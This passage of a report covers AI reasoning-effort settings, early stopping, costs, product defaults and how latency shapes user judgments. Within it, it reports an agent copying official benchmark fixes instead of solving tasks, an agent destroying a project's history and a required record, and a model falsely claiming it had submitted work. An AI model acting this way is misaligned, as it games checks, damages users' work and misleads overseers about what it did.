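For the three users in the table, that is about 10.7, 2.1 and 0.5 percentage points. At exactly that loss the rule gains nothing, so the target should be lower. Dong and colleagues then choose the threshold on questions with known answers that played no part in training:

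1. Run each question with full thinking and with the complete stopping rule, and count the lost questions, since confidence readings can be high by luck.
2. Start with the most cautious threshold and move towards more aggressive ones. A threshold passes if so few losses would have at most a 5% chance of occurring when the true loss rate is at the limit. Stop at the first one that fails.
3. Do the same for caps of different lengths. When choosing between the two kinds of rule, halve the 5% for each.
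4. Use the cheapest option that passed, counting the cost of its checks. If none is cheaper than full thinking, keep full thinking.

With a limit of 5% lost questions and only one kind of rule, a threshold that loses none needs at least 59 test questions to pass, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. With 200 questions, it can lose up to four and still pass. A limit of 0.5%, roughly what the overnight job could accept, requires at least 598 questions with none lost. Where avoiding errors matters much more than saving tokens, the operator may never have enough data to justify stopping early.

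Choosing between LearnStop and a cap in this way saved 23.7% of tokens on average, slightly more than always using either one. LearnStop also needs its own training questions. In the cases where it beat the cap, its savings made up for generating traces for 50 training questions after 330 to 1,480 requests, not counting the work of finding the right answers to those questions.

Retraining the model can save more tokens than adding an external rule. On MATH-500, AdaptThink, a version of a DeepSeek model trained to skip unnecessary thinking, used 56.3% fewer tokens than the original with no loss of accuracy, while the best external rule saved 24.9%. On MMLU-Pro, however, the external cap saved 28.5% and AdaptThink saved 19.6%, and AdaptThink got wrong 9.5% of the questions that the original had answered correctly.

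A threshold also has to match the questions users ask. When Dong and colleagues moved rules from one benchmark to another without adjusting them, LearnStop and the cap each lost more than 5% of the questions in 18 of 44 cases. The failures mostly came from moving to a task with longer traces. A LearnStop threshold chosen on GSM8K lost 21.6% of the questions on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B. Choosing the threshold again on questions from the new task brought the average loss below 5% in all 44 cases. An operator should therefore keep running full thinking on a sample of requests to notice when the questions have changed.

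## Choosing effort settings and defaults for users

Only people who control the software that runs a model can add an early exit. Everyone else has at most an effort setting, and many people never change it, so for them the default determines how long the model thinks.

### What a higher setting buys

Sun and colleagues, whose formula for the cost of waiting appeared earlier, tested eight models at nearly every available effort level. Two of their benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA, need one response per question. In the other two, the model works as an agent. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, and the SWE-Bench Pro sample has 44 problems in real software projects. Most of the researchers work at Together AI, which sells access to downloadable models.

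The table shows the success rates of five of the models at low effort and at the highest level tested.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 81.8% → 90.0% | 49.4% → 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.7% → 97.0% | 86.1% → 89.8% | 65.2% → 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 91.0% → 93.1% | 76.4% → 82.0% |
| Inkling | 77.7% → 94.3% | 65.3% → 87.9% | 31.5% → 37.1% |
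| Kimi K3 | 65.7% → 90.7% | 84.2% → 94.3% | 77.5% → 73.0% |

Higher effort usually raised total scores, especially where a model had a lot of room to improve. But models also failed some tasks that they had solved at a lower level. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to xhigh (extra high) on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had previously solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models lost some Terminal-Bench tasks between their lowest and highest levels.

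This doesn't show that the extra thinking caused those tasks to fail, because Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per effort level. If 30 of the 89 tasks each had a 50% chance of success at either level, an average of 7.5 would change from success to failure, and another 7.5 from failure to success, even if effort had no effect. If 13 results changed by chance alone, the split would be at least as uneven as eight to five more than half the time.

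The researchers also analyzed DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs at each level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained seven between high and xhigh, but Sun and colleagues say that such reversals occur at rates comparable to chance. Users still can't count on a higher level to solve a task that a lower level would have solved.

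Anyone comparing two levels on their own work needs a fairly large sample. GPT-5.6-sol's result changed on 13 of 89 tasks, or about 15%. At that rate, measuring the difference in success to within five percentage points takes about

1.96² · 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 230 tasks

with each task run once at both levels.

### Easy tasks cost more too

Ideally, a model at high effort would still finish an easy task quickly. To test this, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model had solved at every effort level. On those tasks, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

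On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost for such tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, partly because it thought for longer and partly because the agent made 28.4 calls to the model instead of 14.7. Each call resends the task's history as input, so input charges alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60. A user couldn't save all of the extra money, because nobody knows in advance which tasks low effort will solve.

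Turning reasoning off can cost even more. On tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6-luna made an average of 21.5 calls with effort set to "none" and 5.4 at low, and "none" cost 4.58 times as much. If every call adds a similar amount of text, a, and n calls each resend everything so far, then

total input ≈ a · n · (n + 1) / 2

Going from 5.4 calls to 21.5 should therefore multiply the input by about 14. The input cost actually rose about twelvefold, from $0.0021 to $0.0258, and this increase far outweighed the saving on reasoning tokens.

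The "none" setting, which turns thinking off, is not always the least accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% on AIME with thinking off and 72.3% at low effort. Inkling solved 42.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks at "none" and 37.1% at its highest effort level, though the margins of error overlap. Because a model with thinking off may still reason elsewhere in its output, "none" is better treated as a separate mode than as the step below "low".

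### Different work at higher effort

Effort also changes what an agent does. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the setting affects how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets through a task before checking in with the user. At lower effort, Claude is more likely to ask for context than to use tokens working something out.

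On SWE-Bench Pro, models also looked up the official fixes in the project histories more often at higher effort. GPT-5.6-sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. On one task, it repaired the code itself with reasoning off, for $0.19. The xhigh run cost $1.00. It did the same work, then found the official fix, copied it over its own file and checked that the two matched.

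The table compares success at each model's lowest reasoning level with success at its highest, before and after Sun and colleagues removed the fixes.

| Model | With the official fixes available | With the fixes removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
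| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% → 70.5% | 54.5% → 43.2% |
| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 54.5% → 72.7% |

The average gain from higher effort shrank from about 26 percentage points to about 8. The results for single models are uncertain because, with only 44 tasks, each percentage could be off by about 14 points. But a buyer who had chosen an effort level based on the original benchmark would probably have greatly overestimated the gain.

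Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. More checks don't help if they test the wrong thing. GLM-5.2 passed one task at lower effort but failed it at maximum effort, where it cleaned up a software project so thoroughly that it rewrote the project's history and deleted a record the task required it to keep.

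### A ceiling or a multiplier?

Two simple models of an effort setting make different predictions about easy questions:

ceiling: tokens = the smaller of (what the question needs, the limit for that level)

multiplier: tokens = (a factor for that level) · (what the question needs)

If the effort setting works as a ceiling, raising it doesn't change how long the model thinks about an easy question, because the model was already stopping well below the limit. A setting that works as a multiplier lengthens the thinking on easy and hard questions in the same proportion.

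Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, argue that the effort setting acts as a ceiling on reasoning. They tested two gpt-oss models on six kinds of reasoning task at low, medium and high effort. On arithmetic, the average number of reasoning tokens hardly changed between low and high effort. On tasks with longer traces it changed somewhat more, but much less than it varied between tasks. They conclude that training had largely fixed how the models divided their thinking among questions.

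Hu and Wang mainly wanted to know whether effort changes how closely the length of a trace follows the time people need for the same problem. They found no noticeable change, but their tests used only 12 model-task pairs and were inconclusive. The ceiling is also an interpretation of the small change on harder tasks, which would look the same if the setting had a weak effect. They didn't vary the limit to see where traces ran into it.

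Sun and colleagues found that the effort setting acted more like a multiplier, since costs rose even on tasks the models solved at every level. The results may differ because a model has little left to do once it has worked out a sum, whereas a coding agent can always read another file or run another test. If so, leaving the effort high adds little expense on simple questions, at least with gpt-oss, but an agent will probably do extra work even when the task doesn't need it.

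### When more effort is worth paying for

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) provides the clearest case for high effort. An agent must measure how a material conducts, stores and loses heat. It designs up to four heating experiments and fits a supplied simulator to the results. For each of three properties, it reports a range that should have a 95% chance of containing the true value. In 38 of the tasks, the simulator omits some real physics, such as the effect of a glued joint inside the sample. The simulator can then fit the data almost perfectly and still give the wrong properties.

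| Model and setting | Ranges containing the true value | Typical output tokens | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium (default) | 62% | 3,500 | $0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 76% | 5,100 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, xhigh | 97% | 47,200 | $1.54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 93% | 75,700 | $2.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, medium | 85% | 4,100 | $0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, default | 99% | 20,800 | $1.56 |
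| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 98% | 98,300 | $5.55 |

For Opus 5.5, going from the default to xhigh costs another $1.40 and gives, on average, about one more correct range per run. That is cheap for an overnight job if a wrong material property could ruin a design. If someone is waiting for the answer, the extra 43,700 tokens would take about 15 minutes at the speed assumed for the $2 question, and that time is worth about $8.

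The errors at the default setting are also hard to notice, because Opus states its wrong ranges with 95% confidence. Weston and colleagues told the Claude 5.5 models that their ranges assumed the simulator was right and should be wider, but the share of ranges containing the true value didn't change. Opus did name the missing physics more often at higher effort, in 92% of runs at xhigh compared with 35% at the default.

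More effort stopped helping beyond a certain point. At max, Opus failed to submit 33 of 198 runs after reaching the limit on input, and 16 of those runs included a false claim that it had submitted. With the limit doubled, most of the failed runs succeeded, and max did about as well as xhigh but cost much more. Fable 5.2 did slightly worse at max than at its default, probably in part because 60 of its 66 runs reached the same limit. Higher reasoning settings did not measurably improve the accuracy of the ranges given by three older or downloadable models.

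A higher effort setting can also help one model and hurt another on the same questions. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can work out, from seven images from inside a simulated physical apparatus, which hidden controls someone operated at each of six steps. An answer counts only if all six steps are right. Going from low to high effort raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

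Lin and colleagues suggest that more effort may draw attention to details that the model then misreads. Both effort levels also had the same initial output limit, so longer traces may have left Gemini less room to answer, although the researchers asked again when an answer was missing. Sol's results also varied by apparatus. It solved four of ten pendulum problems at low effort and all ten at high, but its score on stressed transparent materials fell from seven out of ten to five. Ten problems are too few to show that effort caused that drop. The two models' opposite overall results are harder to attribute to chance because each is based on 200 questions.

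### Starting low and checking

Laddering spends high effort only where low effort has failed. Let C_L and C_H be the average costs of a low-effort and a high-effort attempt, and p_L the share of tasks that low effort solves. If the retries cost as much as an average high-effort attempt, then

cost of laddering = C_L + (1 − p_L) · C_H

This is less than C_H, the cost of always using high effort, when

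p_L > C_L / C_H

Suppose a task costs an average of $0.30 at low effort and $1.00 at high effort. Laddering (trying low effort first and retrying failures at high effort) is cheaper than always using high effort if low effort solves more than 30% of tasks. If it solves 60%, the average cost is $0.70. However, tasks that fail at low effort are usually harder, so retrying them may cost more than the high-effort average. With the same 60% success rate, the saving disappears if retries cost 1.75 times that average.

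Sun and colleagues used their recorded runs to calculate how laddering would have performed. Compared with always using the highest effort level, the median saving across the models was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on SWE-Bench Pro with the fixes removed. Results on Terminal-Bench were mixed.

| Model | Change in API bill | Change with waiting included |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
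| GPT-5.6-sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash shows how the simple condition can fail. Its low setting solved 56.2% of the tasks, so 43.8% needed a retry. Even if low-effort attempts had cost as much as those at the highest level, and retries had cost the average price, the bill would have risen by only 44%. Either its retries cost at least twice the average, or its low-effort attempts cost more than its high-effort ones.

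Laddering solved at least as many tasks as the highest effort level for every model and benchmark, but this was almost guaranteed because the calculation counts a task as solved if either run solved it. Laddering gets two attempts and an external check, while fixed high effort gets only one attempt. Kimi K3's rise on Terminal-Bench from 73.0% to 84.3% therefore can't all be due to better use of effort.

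A fairer comparison gives every method a second attempt. Sun and colleagues did this with the DeepSWE runs, making a second attempt only if the first failed.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then highest | Highest, then highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
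| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

Laddering, which starts with a low-effort attempt and retries at higher effort, now costs less but solves fewer tasks than using xhigh for both attempts. With GPT-5.6-sol, using xhigh both times costs $2.25 more per task and solves another 3.1% of tasks, or about $73 for each extra task solved. With GPT-5.6-luna, each extra task solved costs about 87 cents, so a user who values a solved task at $2 would do better to skip the low-effort attempt.

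All of this depends on a check that recognizes failures. If low effort is right 60% of the time and the check passes a quarter of the wrong results, 10% of all tasks end with a wrong result and never get a high-effort attempt. Without a check, the model would have to choose its effort in advance. Sun and colleagues tested this by showing each model the task and asking for the lowest effort level that would solve it. The models' choices were not consistently better than levels assigned at random.

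### Claude Code's default

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the best-documented case of a company changing a default effort setting. In February 2026, the company released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, its coding agent, with effort set to high. Some users complained that it occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

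In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort had given "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks. It also avoided occasional very long waits and made usage limits last longer. But users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Some users suspected Anthropic of saving scarce computing power for other projects, which the company denied.

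Anthropic says it explained the change in a message inside the program. It then added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, yet most users stayed on medium. Users told the company they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks. On April 7 Anthropic restored the high default and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff". For the next model, Opus 4.7, it set the default one level higher, at xhigh.

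Two other mistakes make the complaints harder to interpret. From March 26, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep responses short, and one later test showed a 3% drop in performance. Both came too late to explain the complaints from the first three weeks of March, but they probably added to later ones. Anthropic published no figures for the effect of medium effort alone, so outsiders can't tell how large it was.

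The internal tests weren't necessarily wrong. A default can be better on most tasks and still be worse on average. Suppose medium effort saves the user $1 in time and tokens on four tasks out of five, but on the fifth it makes a mistake that costs $6 to repair. The average effect per task is

0.8 · $1 − 0.2 · $6 = −$0.40

Most users kept the medium setting, but that doesn't show they preferred it. They may not have known that the setting was responsible for a poor result, or which tasks needed more effort. A company should therefore judge a default by its average value to the people who will never change it, and should include serious failures in that average.

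The right default also depends on the model and the task. Anthropic's apps now mark one level as the default for each model. Weston and colleagues left the setting alone in their tests, so Opus 5.5 ran at medium. That was too low for experiments with a flawed simulator, though it may suit most other requests.

### ChatGPT's changing controls

OpenAI has tried choosing the amount of thinking for the user. When it launched GPT-5 in 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent some questions to a reasoning model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said soon afterwards that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

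In December 2025, OpenAI removed the automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the automatic switching. OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximize choice", according to a release note quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI also said that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat.

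Gizmodo saw the change mainly as a way to cut costs. Both explanations could be true, since people who use a chatbot for quick questions may dislike waiting, and reasoning costs OpenAI money. But fewer than 1% of free users had used a reasoning model before the router chose one for them. If free users went back to their old habits, the change removed most of the reasoning they received. OpenAI hasn't published how much that reasoning had improved their answers.

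The router had also sent conversations with signs of mental distress to reasoning models, which OpenAI said responded better. The company stopped doing this for free users partly because it considered GPT-5.2 Instant better at handling such conversations than earlier fast models. The default matters more for people in distress because they are unlikely to open a menu and ask for more reasoning.

In August 2026, OpenAI changed the controls again (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). Plus and Pro subscribers got a slider for how much thought goes into each response. Android Authority lists its positions as Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with unlimited text chats and a Think button for harder questions. A picture in the announcement shows the button next to a box titled "Get smarter answers", which offers either deeper reasoning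 or an upgrade to Plus. OpenAI has since moved ChatGPT to GPT-6 models.

An effort slider lets users choose a setting based on how much a question matters to them, which no router can determine. But they have to guess whether more thinking would help, and Sun and colleagues found that even the models couldn't predict this well. Showing users afterwards how often a higher setting had changed the answer to similar questions would make the choice easier.

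### Prices that mislead

Developers who pay by the token also can't predict their costs from the price list alone, because it doesn't show how many tokens a model will use. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared the models in pairs. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower listed price cost more to use. In a revised version with 12 sets of tasks, including agent tasks, the share was 32%.

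On one AIME problem, GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Both answers were correct and similar in length. Gemini's output tokens cost $3 per million and GPT-5.2's cost $14, so Gemini would have been cheaper only if it had used less than 4.7 times as many. Including the answers, it used about 12 times as many and cost about 2.5 times as much. Across all nine sets, Gemini 3 Flash cost $643 and GPT-5.2 cost $527.

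When Chen, Zhang and colleagues excluded the cost of thinking tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared. The largest reversal, in which Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, may overstate the problem, because Haiku seems to have run without extended thinking. The comparison also covers only cost, and a more expensive model may still be worth using if it gets more answers right. The researchers set the models to use their full reasoning ability, and lower effort settings could change which models cost more.

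Even a test on the right model doesn't predict what a single request will cost, because thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 across repeated runs of the same question. Buyers should therefore compare the average cost per solved task over many typical requests, at the effort level they intend to use.

### Who gains from longer thinking

How a company charges affects which mistakes in the default cost it money, and under token billing it can gain from overthinking. In the $2 example, a company that charges $0.01 per 1,000 tokens takes in 2 cents if the model stops at 2,000 tokens, the best point for a waiting user. If the model continues to 7,000 tokens, the company takes in 7 cents, while the user's net value falls from $1.05 to $0.35.

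Under a flat subscription, the incentive reverses, and the company saves money when the model thinks less. Suppose 1,000 tokens cost the company half a cent to produce. If it gives a subscriber with an overnight job no thinking instead of 6,000 tokens, it saves 3 cents and the subscriber loses 92 cents in expected value. In both cases the company gains far less than the user loses, so a company that loses customers over bad defaults has good reason to avoid them. The risk of bad defaults is greatest when users can't tell that the default was at fault.

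These incentives are weaker than they look. When all of a company's chips are busy, generating longer traces for one customer only displaces tokens it could have sold to another. Subscriptions also usually have limits, and higher effort uses up a subscriber's allowance sooner, according to Anthropic's help page on effort levels. Someone who keeps running out may buy a larger plan, so a tight limit gives the company some reason to favor longer thinking, as token billing does.

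The evidence only partly fits the incentives. OpenAI reduced reasoning for the users who paid it least. Anthropic lowered the default effort in a product that many people use through subscriptions, but not for customers who paid per token through its developer interface. However, Anthropic raised the default again within five weeks. The Decoder also reports that some users suspected OpenAI's router of sending expensive requests to cheaper models, but their suspicion doesn't establish how the router worked.

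Companies that charge by the token don't always produce the longest traces. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, an older comparison, found that downloadable models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. It attributes the difference to closed-model companies shortening their traces to cut costs. Competition on price could also lead companies to shorten traces.

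Sun and colleagues want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each effort level controls, including the token budget and how the agent behaves. That would help users compare levels, but it wouldn't show whether the extra reasoning was necessary.

### Does waiting make an answer seem better?

People might accept longer thinking because they see it as a sign of care. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), participants received answers from the same model after different delays. Those who waited 2 seconds for an answer to begin rated the answers as less thoughtful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds did, and as less useful than those who waited 9 seconds did. The delay alone produced these differences, so a user's impression that a slow model has thought hard is poor evidence that it has.

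Delay does more harm in conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked with animated characters that responded after different delays. Longer delays made the characters seem less competent and made people less willing to talk to them again. About 57% of participants preferred the characters that took 1.5 seconds to respond, and 61% disliked those that took 6.5 seconds.

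In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied ordinary use of compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Busy servers sometimes slowed answers for reasons unrelated to their content, so the researchers could separate the effect of waiting from that of the text. In 324,029 conversations, slower answers gained no detectable advantage in the votes. The data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for a doubling of the wait.

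Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. Users in ordinary ChatGPT use were also less likely to continue after a delayed reply. These delays came from congestion, and people might be more patient with a model that is visibly thinking. Visitors who don't ask a second question may also have gotten all they needed from the first answer. But the content of the answers can't easily explain the difference, because the delays were unrelated to the content.

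Speed had the opposite effect when the whole answer appeared at once. compar:IA sometimes showed a stored copy of an earlier answer instead of having the model write a new one. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when visitors watched it being written and 29% when it appeared instantly. Visitors also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often. The way an answer appears therefore affects how people judge its quality.

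Votes in which visitors compare two answers side by side give a company limited evidence for choosing a default. A delay that affects both answers can't change which one wins, even if it makes people give up. Chen, Zhu and Zheng detected that effect only by checking whether visitors asked another question. A company testing a longer-thinking default needs to measure accuracy on questions with known answers and track how many users leave, because satisfaction ratings can miss both.
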